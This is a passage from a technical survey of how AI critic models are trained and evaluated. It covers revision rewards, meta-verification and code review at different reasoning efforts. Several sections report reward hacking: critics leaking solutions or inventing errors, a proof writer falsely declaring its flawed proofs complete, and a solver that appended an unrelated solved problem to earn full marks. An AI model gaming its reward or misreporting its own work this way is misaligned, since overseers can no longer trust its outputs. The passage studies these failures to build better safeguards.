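| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
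| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |

The trained critic and GPT-4o helped repair about the same number of programs, but the trained critic's advice broke fewer than half as many as GPT-4o's. After five rounds of critique and revision, the model with the trained critic solved 16.24% of the full set of problems.

The critic also helped a stronger model, GPT-4o. Five rounds of revision raised the share of CodeContests problems GPT-4o solved from 20.61% to 25.45%. But on LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, one critique from the trained critic raised GPT-4o's score from 32.32% to only 33.39%, while one from the untrained version raised it to 35.36%.

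Reinforcement learning barely improved the critic's verdicts. Its average F1 score for recognizing passing and failing programs on CodeContests was 61.2 before training, 68.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 69.1 after reinforcement learning. Training with the revision reward mainly improved the critic's advice.

### When a critic solves the task itself

A critic can earn the revision reward without finding a flaw by solving the task itself and putting the correct answer in the critique for the reviser to copy. Such a critic may be useful, but it can help only with tasks it can solve, even when checking an answer would be easier than producing one.

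Xie and colleagues told their critic not to provide direct solutions, but one of its published critiques comes close to providing one. The task was to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. The program counted the two groups separately and added the totals, so it double-counted substrings that belonged to both. The critique mentions this overlap but also falsely claims that the program misses some substrings. It recommends using nested loops to examine every substring.

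A reviser that follows this advice will probably produce a correct but slower program, so the false complaint would not reduce the reward. This pattern may help explain why 16.61% of the LiveCodeBench programs revised with the trained critic's advice ran out of time, compared with 10.54% of the original programs.

Yang, Chen and colleagues compared their critic, DeepCritic, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They told both critics to stop at the first error, but the DeepSeek model often continued to the end and wrote out the correct answer. Its critiques raised a small model's accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 74.0% to 80.0%, compared with 77.2% for DeepCritic. The researchers reported the 80.0% separately because it partly measures the DeepSeek model's own ability to solve problems.

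Tang and colleagues used fixed rules to screen out leaked solutions when they chose examples for supervised fine-tuning. Their reward for reinforcement learning did not penalize leaks, so a critic could still have learned to leak solutions at that stage.

### Combining the two rewards

Tang and colleagues combined the rewards because better verdicts had not led to better revisions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 10,000 critiques from a larger reasoning model, all with correct verdicts. On answers to the AIME 2025 problems, the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. Yet only 15.0% of the problems were solved after revision, compared with 14.5% with the untrained critic and 14.4% with no critic. Many critiques reached the right verdict by superficial reasoning or gave only vague advice.

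The 80.6% is also less impressive than it looks. About 86% of the model's ordinary answers to these problems were wrong. If the test answers had the same mix, a critic that rejected every answer would have scored higher.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers selected about 120,000 mathematics problems and kept at most one right and one wrong answer to each. The total reward was

verdict reward + *λ* × revision reward,

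where *λ* sets the weight of the revision reward. The second term counted only when the answer was wrong and the critic had said so. To save computation, they trained for 600 steps with *λ* = 0 and then for 300 steps with *λ* = 1.

The first stage raised the share of AIME 2025 problems solved after revision from 15.0% to 18.5%, and the second raised it to 21.2%. Tang and colleagues also ran a second stage with the verdict reward alone, to separate the effect of the revision reward from that of longer training. That critic reached 19.6%, so most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning came from the verdict reward, and the revision reward added 1.6 percentage points.

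They repeated the training with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The second stage raised the result on AIME 2025 from 55.1% to 56.3%, but results fell slightly on AIME 2024 and on a set of olympiad problems. The revision reward may matter less for a critic that already reasons well.

The longer critiques were also better at locating errors. The first critic's average output grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens, and the reasoning model's grew from 3,000 to 8,000. On ProcessBench, the reasoning model's F1 score for finding the first wrong step rose from 68.8 to 77.1, although its training data had no labels for individual steps.

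Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, explain why the revision reward can fail on its own. They trained small critics on school mathematics with three versions of this reward. Rewarding either a correct final answer or the change in correctness made the critic too cautious. It learned to leave right answers alone but did not get much better at correcting wrong ones. The third version gave 1 for repairing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for preserving a right one. This made the critic too aggressive, and its advice continued to turn right answers into wrong ones.

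All three versions improved the critic's verdicts on either right or wrong answers and worsened them on the other. A critic that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones has to lean towards either changing answers or leaving them alone, and the details of the reward determine which.

Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages of 500 steps each. The first used only the verdict reward. The second used the revision reward plus 0.2 times the verdict reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage critic. The problems came from three mathematics datasets. Before training the critic, they had trained the answer-writing model to follow critiques faithfully.

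On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 45.7% without a critic. It solved 53.9% with a critic trained by GRPO on the revision reward alone, as in CTRL, and 58.4% with the two-stage critic. The gap in verdict accuracy was larger, with the CTRL-style critic scoring 71.4% and the two-stage critic 85.2%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the full two-stage method reached 48.6% on MATH, compared with 47.6% without the first stage and 45.9% without the second.

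Other researchers have since combined the rewards in similar ways. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) treats the verdict reward as a noisy measure of a critique's quality. Adding an estimate based on several revised answers improved both the model's critiques and its own solutions. *ProCrit* (2026), which detects sarcasm in posts with text and images, rewards the critic for accurate scores and for feedback that leads to a verifiable correction.

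### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

In all of these projects except *Heimdall*, reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning. Yang, Guo and colleagues found the first stage necessary because their base model hardly ever produced a usable critique and sometimes just repeated its instructions. The table shows what each stage added:

| Source | Test | Baseline | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
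|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | CodeContests, solved after one revision | 7.9% (no critic) | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Tang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | AIME 2025, solved after one revision | 14.4% (no critic) | 15.0% | 21.2% |
| Tang and colleagues, reasoning model | AIME 2025, solved after one revision | 49.1% (no critic) | 51.3% | 56.3% |
| Xi and colleagues, 7B model | MATH, solved after one revision | 45.7% (no critic) | 51.8% | 58.4% |
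| Yang, Chen and colleagues | Three error-finding benchmarks, F1 | 34.1 (untrained critic) | 54.1 | 67.1 |
| Yang, Guo and colleagues, 7B model | Five mathematics benchmarks, best of 16 solutions | 61.8% (majority vote) | 62.2% | 63.0% |

Reinforcement learning helped in every row, but the comparison is not quite fair to supervised fine-tuning, because the reinforcement learning stage starts from the fine-tuned critic, uses more computation and usually adds new training answers. Xie and colleagues come closest to an equal comparison. They used the same programming problems in both stages, although the reinforcement learning stage used four solutions to each problem instead of one.

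Xi and colleagues included a stronger form of fine-tuning called STaR. They repeatedly fine-tuned the critic on those of its own critiques that led to correct revisions, so it learned from much the same signal as a critic trained on the revision reward. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 54.1% of problems with the STaR critic, about the same as with the CTRL-style critic. But on a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the STaR critic lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 57.9%, while the CTRL-style critic raised it to 65.0%. The choice of reward seems to matter as much as the choice between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

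The gains were smaller outside mathematics, the only subject on which Tang and colleagues had trained their critics. The critic based on a reasoning model raised the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved from 51.0% to 54.1%, but raised the score on a set of graduate-level science questions only from 58.7% to 59.3%. These tests measure verdicts, error locations and corrected answers. They do not count nitpicks, and they count a hallucinated issue only when it changes one of those outcomes.

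### Training a critic alongside the model it criticizes

A critic trained against one fixed model may become less useful as that model improves. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) shows this with agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. When the researchers froze the critic, its feedback helped less and less as the agent learned. Their method, ECHO, uses GRPO to train the critic and the agent together, and rewards the critic for the improvement that follows its feedback.

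*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to creative writing and long research reports, which have no answer key. The actor is the model that writes and revises the text. In a preliminary experiment, a judge model rated critiques from larger critics more highly, but the same actor's revisions were hardly any better. A good critique may be too difficult for a particular actor to apply.

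The GRPO reward, TAISCORE, is an overall score from 1 to 10 given by gpt-oss-120B, a large open-weight model used as a judge. The judge reads the instructions, the first draft, the critique and the revision together. Before giving the score, it rates whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the actor followed it, whether the targeted aspect improved, and whether the text still fits the instructions.

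In each of three rounds, the researchers trained the critic on revisions by the current actor, then trained the actor to prefer its improved revisions to its first drafts. Both models had 8 billion parameters. On WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks, the actor's score without feedback rose from 72.3 to 76.7. An actor trained once with a fixed TAISCORE critic reached 76.0, and one trained with critiques from gpt-oss-120B itself reached 75.4.

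A revision may improve simply because the actor has had a second try. Kim and colleagues tested this by giving the original actor different kinds of feedback on the same drafts:

| Feedback | Gain on WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Generic critique | 1.01 |
| TAISCORE critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| TAISCORE critique of the right draft | 2.78 |

About a third of the full gain therefore required no critique. Critics trained only on revision quality produced a gain of 2.11, and those trained only on critique quality produced a gain of 1.90.

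Because a model supplies the reward, the critic could learn to raise that model's scores without improving the revisions. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 independently score 800 of the same revisions, and it chose the same best critique as the reward model for 89.5% of the prompts. Human readers also compared texts from two actors for 50 prompts. They preferred the actor trained in alternation with its critic in 36 cases and the one trained with a fixed critic in five, and most of the rest were ties.

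How much a critic helped depended partly on which actor it had been trained for. An 8-billion-parameter actor's WritingBench score rose by 3.63 points when it was trained with a critic made for it. The score rose by only 2.75 and 2.29 points with critics made for two smaller actors, although all three critics had started from the same model and used the same training procedure.

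## Training a critic to give true reasons

A critic rewarded only for its verdict gets the same reward for rejecting a flawed proof over an invented error as for finding the real one. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) fixed this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* by having a second model check the critic's complaints during training. Their model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, both writes and criticizes mathematical proofs.

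### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, measured how often critics are right for the wrong reasons. They had 11 models judge 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts had marked the errors in each flawed proof, and another model compared the critiques with the experts' notes. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning effort, rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% for reasons that matched the notes. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore had wrong or incomplete reasons.

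The problem also affects critics that choose the better of two answers, since a guess is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared the reasons given by such critics, all 2025 models, with those of human reviewers. When the critics chose correctly, their critiques were flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. The measure may count a valid point as flawed if the human reviewers did not raise it. When models solved mathematics problems in the same study, they hardly ever reached a right answer through invalid reasoning, because a wrong method seldom leads to the exact answer. Rewarding only the outcome is therefore much safer for training a solver than for training a critic.

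### The reward in DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for a proof and had an earlier DeepSeek model write the proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or critical gap.

The critic reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It writes a critique that lists any problems it finds, then gives a score on the same scale. If *s* is the experts' score and *s′* is the critic's, then

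*R*<sub>score</sub> = 1 − |*s′* − *s*|.

If a proof deserves a score of 0, a critic gets half the reward for scoring it 0.5 and none for scoring it 1. A second term, *R*<sub>format</sub>, is 1 if the critique follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.

After training a first critic with these two terms, Shao and colleagues asked experts to rate its critiques. They used the ratings to train a meta-verifier, a model that reads the problem, the proof and the critique and rates the critique as follows:

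- 0 if every defect it names is invented;
- 0.5 if some of the defects are invented, or if they are all real but the critique misdescribes something or gives a score that does not fit them;
- 1 otherwise.

This rating, *R*<sub>meta</sub>, became the third term of the critic's reward:

*R* = *R*<sub>format</sub> × *R*<sub>score</sub> × *R*<sub>meta</sub>.

Because the terms are multiplied, a critique that gets 0 on any of them earns nothing.

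An invented example shows the effect. The task is to prove that the product of three consecutive integers is divisible by 6. The proof correctly observes that at least one of the integers is even. It then argues that their sum is a multiple of 3, so their product must be one too. That does not follow: 1, 1 and 4 add up to 6, but their product is 4. Suppose that the experts score this proof 0 and that the critic writes four critiques:

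- Critique A explains the mistake about the sum and gives a score of 0.
- Critique B claims that three consecutive integers can all be odd, which is false, and also gives a score of 0.
- Critique C makes both complaints and gives a score of 0.
- Critique D finds nothing wrong and gives a score of 1.

| Critique | *R*<sub>score</sub> | *R*<sub>meta</sub> | Reward without meta-verification | Reward with meta-verification |
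|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: real error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: invented error | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: both | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D: no error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Shao and colleagues trained with GRPO, which calculates each response's advantage by comparing its reward with the rest of the group. Without meta-verification, A, B and C each have an advantage of +0.58, so training reinforces the invented error as strongly as the real one. With meta-verification, A has an advantage of +1.51, C has +0.30, and B and D each have −0.90.

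Critique D gets full marks from the meta-verifier because its instructions are to treat a critique without complaints as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. The meta-verifier therefore checks precision but not recall, and only the score reward penalizes a missed flaw. If a proof has two fatal errors, a critique that describes one of them and gives a score of 0 still earns the full reward.

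On proofs kept out of training, the critiques' average quality rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's scores remained just as accurate. However, these ratings came from the meta-verifier, whose ratings had also served as the training reward, so some of the rise could come from critiques fitted to the meta-verifier's ratings.

Kong and colleagues ran a more independent test. They rewarded one critic for its verdict alone and another for both its verdict and its reasons, then compared only the critics' verdicts with those of experts. Rewarding the reasons raised recall from 67.3% to 72.1%, while the false rejection rate stayed at about 34%. The test had only 94 proofs, so the gain amounts to fewer than five proofs. Their meta-verifier's task was also easier than that of DeepSeek's, because it could compare each critique with an expert's notes on the same proof.

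### Labels without human graders

A critic also needs new training data as the model that writes the proofs improves, because the remaining errors become harder to find. Human experts take longer to score such proofs, so Shao and colleagues first helped them by generating several critiques of each one. They noticed that the experts were now mostly checking complaints, which is easier than searching a proof for errors, and which the meta-verifier had already learned to do. They then automated the whole procedure:

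1. The critic writes *n* independent critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each critique that reports a problem *m* times. A critique is upheld if most of these checks confirm its findings.
3. The procedure looks at the critiques that gave the lowest score. If at least *k* of them are upheld, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If the checks uphold no complaint in any critique, the proof is labelled 1.
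5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose *n* is 8, *m* is 5 and *k* is 2. Three critiques give the proof 0, one gives it 0.5 and four give it 1. The meta-verifier makes 20 checks, five for each of the four critiques that report a problem. If it upholds two of the three critiques that gave 0, the label is 0. If it upholds only one of them, the proof gets no automatic label. If it upholds none of the four, the label is 1.

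The repeated critiques make it more likely that at least one finds a subtle error, and the checks prevent an invented error from lowering the label. This procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

However, the procedure guards better against marking a sound proof as flawed than against marking a flawed proof as sound. It marks a sound proof as flawed only if *k* separate critiques make false complaints that survive a vote. But it gives a flawed proof a perfect label whenever all *n* critiques miss the flaw, and the meta-verifier cannot catch this error because it does not check for omissions. The next critic would then learn to accept that kind of flaw.

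### Teaching the proof writer to criticize itself

Shao and colleagues used the critic's score as the reward for training a proof writer. When they asked the writer to produce a proof and evaluate it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the critic could easily find flaws. They therefore added a reward for honest self-criticism. If *R*<sub>Y</sub> is the critic's score for the proof and *R*<sub>Z</sub> is the reward for the self-critique, the total is

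*R* = *R*<sub>format</sub> × (0.76 *R*<sub>Y</sub> + 0.24 *R*<sub>Z</sub>).

*R*<sub>Z</sub> is the product of a score reward and a meta-verification rating, as in the critic's own training. These are the rewards for some typical responses, if the meta-verifier follows its instructions:

| Critic's score for the proof | Self-critique | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correctly reports no errors | 1.00 |
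| 0.5 | Admits the minor error | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Claims the proof is complete | 0.50 |
| 0 | Admits the fatal error | 0.24 |
| 0 | Claims the proof is complete | 0 |

Honesty always receives a higher reward than a false claim, but a correct proof receives a far higher reward than an honest account of a bad one. The best strategy is to look for errors and fix them before answering.

The writer's scores for its own proofs helped identify the better ones. Shao and colleagues ran 32 independent attempts at each of 31 problems considered for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the writer could revise its proof up to seven times in each attempt. The proofs it scored highest were clearly better than the average attempt, although the judge was DeepSeek's own critic.

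### Searching for a proof that survives 64 critiques

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and then 64 critiques of each, for a total of 4,096 critiques. In each later round, the search kept the 64 proofs with the best average scores and paired each with eight of its critiques, preferring those that reported a problem. The model wrote one revised proof for each of these 512 pairs, and the revised proofs were added to the pool. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 critiques, or after 16 rounds.

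Experts graded the best proof for each problem. The model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six problems and part of another, also enough for gold. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. When the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real gaps in its proof. These results come from combining the trained model with a very large search, so they do not measure how much meta-verification contributed.

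Other models have since overtaken them. The methods soon spread to a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which reached the gold threshold at IMO 2025 and the 2025 China Mathematical Olympiad, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). In July 2026, dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company RedNote, became the first AI model to get a perfect score at the IMO, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

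Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) built on DeepSeek's design in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. Their system, based on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 30 points at IMO 2026, one more than a gold medal required. They kept the search and most of the reward design but removed the reward for self-criticism. Three versions of the model wrote proofs, and two of them also judged every proof during the search. A proof system can therefore be strong without that reward, at least when more than one version of the model checks each proof.

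Their contest also exposed a weakness of model critics. When time ran out, the system's critics estimated its score at about 32 points, and a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 later gave about the same estimate. The whole difference from the official score came from two problems on which the human graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that all these models share a blind spot. More critiques from similar models would not correct such an error, and a meta-verifier with the same blind spot might reject a critique that noticed it.

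### Step labels without known answers

DeepSeek's method still needed expert scores to start with. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried to train critics of mathematical solutions without expert labels or known answers. They had a 14-billion-parameter model write eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and a 32-billion-parameter model judge every step. They compared several ways of improving these judgements before using them as training examples.

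In step voting, the larger model judges each solution 16 times, and the majority decides whether each step is correct. One critique that agrees with the majority on every step then becomes the training example. In meta-critique, the model criticizes its own first critique, looking for missed errors, false alarms and faulty reasoning, and then merges the two critiques. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, it looks for missed errors as well as false alarms, has no special training for the task, and rewrites the critique instead of scoring it.

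Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter critics on the results and tested them on ProcessBench, where a critic must find the first wrong step. One version of the critic gave only a judgement of each step, and the other also explained it. Their F1 scores were:

| Source of the training examples | Judgements only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Single critique | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Single critique, with the known answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
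| Vote on the overall verdict, then meta-critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on the overall verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Step voting worked best, and even beat training examples written with access to the known answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that because the larger model could see the answer, it tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and reject sound steps in those that did not. Adding a meta-critique after the vote on the overall verdict changed little for one version and lowered the other's score. However, none of these critics started from a reasoning model, and a stronger model might produce better meta-critiques.

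The explanations helped more when the critics supplied rewards for training a 7-billion-parameter problem solver. On three competition benchmarks, the solver scored 41.1% when trained with the critic that explained its judgements and 34.0% with the critic that did not, even though the latter had the higher F1 score. Across six benchmarks, the solver averaged 47.4% with the explaining critic and 43.9% with rewards based on the known answers.

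The solver also found ways to exploit the critics. In one run, it ended its solution with an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The critic judged the added problem and gave full marks, while the solver's real accuracy fell to almost zero. Strict rules on solution format stopped this. Step voting would not have stopped it, because it improves a critic's training examples but does not check the critic's later judgments.

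### Learning from human critiques

Open-ended tasks such as creative writing have no proof to check, so the best guide to a good reason may be what human reviewers wrote. But human critiques are expensive. In *EnGRICH* (October 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues trained critics to choose the better of two answers. Only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs came with a human critique.

They first trained a helper model, MetaCritic, on the human critiques. For each pair of answers, it lists the key points that a good critique should cover. It then labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the critic's text. If *m*, *u* and *e* are the numbers of points with these labels, the quality of the critique is

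*q* = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*).

A critique that covers three points correctly, omits one and misstates one has a quality *q* of 6/9, or about 0.67. If it had omitted the last two points, its quality would be 0.75, because a misstatement lowers quality more than an omission does. The critic's reward is 1 + *λq* when it prefers the right answer and 0 when it prefers the wrong one, where *λ* sets the weight of the reasons.

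This reward differs from DeepSeek's in two ways. It penalizes omissions but not invented complaints about things that are not on the list of key points. It also adds the reward for reasons instead of multiplying by it, so the right choice with worthless reasons still earns 1. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) also compares critiques with human reasons, but it multiplies the rewards for the choice and the reasons, as DeepSeek does. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference explanations. When several critiques reach the same correct verdict, its method trains the critic to prefer the better-justified ones.

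When every critique in a GRPO group chose the wrong answer, the critic would normally learn nothing from that group. Li and colleagues used the key points in these cases too. They showed the critic the key points and their labels, without revealing the right choice, and asked it to revise one critique. If the revision chose correctly, it replaced the original in the group.

A 4-billion-parameter critic averaged 69.2% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 65.9% for GRPO with a reward for the choice alone. A 12-billion-parameter critic averaged 70.3%, compared with 67.4% for GRPO with that reward. When Li and colleagues removed the quality term from the larger critic's reward, the share of correct choices with unreliable critiques rose from 17.1% to 25.8%. GPT-5.5 judged reliability by comparing the critiques with human ones.

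The better critics also worked better as reward models. Li and colleagues used the 12-billion-parameter critics to train a small chatbot, then tested how well it followed precise instructions. Its score fell from 84.8% to 83.7% with the critic trained on choices alone, but rose to 87.1% with the EnGRICH critic.

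## Longer deliberation before the verdict

Training determines what a critic can do, but its user decides how much work it does on each answer. Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how much they think, use tools and write. At a higher setting, a critic costs more to run and usually catches more flaws, though the gains level off at different points for different models and tasks.

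### What a critic does with extra tokens

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a critique by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. The problem was to find the whole number *n* from 0 to 180 for which cos *n*° equals cos 568°. The solution being critiqued correctly subtracted 360° to reach cos 208°. It then used the false rule cos *θ* = cos (180° − *θ*), which leads to 28 instead of the right answer, 152.

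The critic approved the first steps, then checked whether the rule was correct. It recalled several true facts about the cosine, but none of them settled the question, so it tried *θ* = 30°, which makes one side of the rule √3/2 and the other −√3/2. The critic concluded that the rule was false and correctly identified the step that contained the error. Without reasoning before its verdict, it would have had to judge the rule from memory.

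*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) describes similar habits in a critique of a program. The critic worked out what each part of the code did, looked for unusual inputs the program might mishandle, checked its own criticism and went back to the original problem statement. Models also do these things when they solve problems, which may be why general training in reasoning improves critics.

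A critic with access to tools can also run the program. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, studied 232 reviews in which a model rejected a code change. In 216 of them, the review gave either a specific input and its output or a command the model had run and its result. A developer can check such a complaint in minutes.

### Finding the first wrong step

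ProcessBench was the first large test of whether longer deliberation improves critics' verdicts. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,400 solutions by 12 open-weight models to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or confirmed that there was none. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because fewer than three experts agreed. The labels include errors that an answer key would miss. In the hardest of the four problem sets, 51.8% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step.

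OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini had an F1 score of 87.9, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. On the hardest set, o1-mini located the first error in 74.8% of the flawed solutions, compared with 45.2% for GPT-4o, and accepted 91.7% of the sound ones, compared with 65.6%. o1-mini therefore did not find more errors simply by being stricter.

QwQ-32B-Preview, another early reasoning model, was less reliable. It scored 71.5 with a majority vote over eight critiques, but averaged about 49 with a single critique, below the roughly 59 of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger non-reasoning model.

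*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* compares two ways of making such models do more work on the same benchmark. In the first, the critic reads the whole solution eight times and takes a majority vote. In the second, it examines each step in a separate chain of thought, with the earlier steps as context. The solutions average 7.56 steps, so the two methods cost about the same. The F1 scores were:

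| Critic | One reading | Vote over eight readings | Each step separately | Each step separately, with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

For all four models, checking each step separately worked better than voting, and combining the two worked best. None of these models was specially trained as a critic, yet using both methods, the three larger ones beat a 72-billion-parameter model trained to score steps, which reached 78.3.

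The step-by-step method lowered the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on school arithmetic from 83.9 to 80.3, but raised it on the hardest set from 67.7 to 75.0. One likely reason for the drop is that each check can raise a false alarm. If a critic wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 15% of sound eight-step solutions (1 − 0.98⁸). When critics judged final answers, those that worked step by step rejected more correct answers than those that judged the whole solution at once, but the answers they accepted were more likely to be correct.

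The longer critiques also helped to choose among solutions. Across seven benchmarks, solvers were right 38.2% of the time without a critic and 52.0% when the best reasoning critic chose among eight solutions. The 72-billion-parameter step scorer reached 50.6% with 64 solutions, using a similar or larger total amount of compute. Accuracy with one weak scorer fell from 40.2% with two solutions to 35.5% with 64, because more candidates meant more chances to pick a wrong answer that it overrated.

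Reasoning models kept their lead on harder tests. Pandit and colleagues tested critics on the recent olympiad problems in Hard2Verify. GPT-5 scored 69.7 for finding the first error, compared with 57.3 for the older reasoning model o3 and 21.3 for GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. Llama 3.3 70B, also not a reasoning model, scored 2.5, down from 58.0 on ProcessBench. The weaker critics approved nearly every step.

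Locating the first error is harder than judging individual steps, even for a strong critic. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests both tasks on records of agents using tools. Gemini 3 Flash Preview labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of cases. An early mistake can cause several later ones, which may be easier to see.

### Raising the effort of a single model

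GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 differ in much more than their use of reasoning, so comparisons between models cannot measure the value of longer thinking. A better test is to change one model's effort setting and keep everything else the same.

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) varied the reasoning effort of critics that also had a reference proof. Raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's effort from the default setting to high increased the cost of judging 200 proofs from $7.07 to $28.61, but its agreement with human pass-or-fail grades stayed at 84.0%. Effort made a large difference to GPT-OSS-120B, a cheap open-weight model, which at its highest setting did as well as Gemini for a total of 32 cents.

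More thinking cannot make up for missing evidence. *PlaylistEval* (2026) tests critics on very long videos, where the main difficulty is finding the relevant moment. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 51.7% at minimal effort to 59.2% at low effort, but only to 59.7% at high effort, even though the model wrote nearly twice as much as at low effort.

Better instructions can also partly replace extra thinking. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) looks at critics that search clinical notes for omissions. With one prompt, high reasoning effort raised the critic's score from 0.546 to 0.669. With an engineered prompt, the score was already 0.635 without reasoning, and high effort added only 0.013, which could be chance. The model may have been unable to follow some of the first prompt's instructions without reasoning.

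*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) finds a similar division between tasks. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and programming, where a critic has to check intermediate steps, and made little difference for short factual answers. In some cases it led the critic to consider irrelevant factors and reach a worse judgement.

### Claude models reviewing code at three effort settings

The most detailed evidence on effort comes from the November 2026 experiment by Shen and colleagues. They had three Anthropic models review the same 90 patches (proposed changes to a program) at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. The models, from largest to smallest, were Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Coding agents had written the patches to fix reported issues in Django, a Python web framework.

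All the patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. The researchers used a stronger set of tests, SWE-ABS, to identify patches that were plausible but wrong. After correcting some labels by hand, they counted 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct.

Each reviewer had the text of the issue and a copy of the code with the patch applied. It could read files, run commands and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and could not see the official fix. Its instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, so remarks about style could not justify a rejection. These were the results:

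| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | False acceptance rate | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 | 67% | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 | 47% | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 | 45% | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 | 65% | 2 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 | 60% | 3 | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 | 49% | 3 | $0.047 |
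| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 | 78% | 2 | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 | 64% | 7 | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 | 51% | 4 | $0.008 |

Every model caught more wrong patches at high effort than at low effort. The difference was statistically significant for Opus and Haiku. At high effort, Sonnet caught 12 wrong patches that it missed at low effort, but missed three that it caught at low effort. This difference was just short of the study's threshold for significance. False rejections hardly changed for Opus and Sonnet. Haiku's rose from two to seven at medium effort and then fell to four.

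The researchers also calculated the price of each additional catch, which is the extra cost of reviewing all 90 patches divided by the number of extra wrong patches caught:

| Model | Change in effort | Extra wrong patches caught | Change in false rejections | Cost per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low to medium | 11 | 0 | $0.41 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium to high | 1 | 0 | $2.30 |
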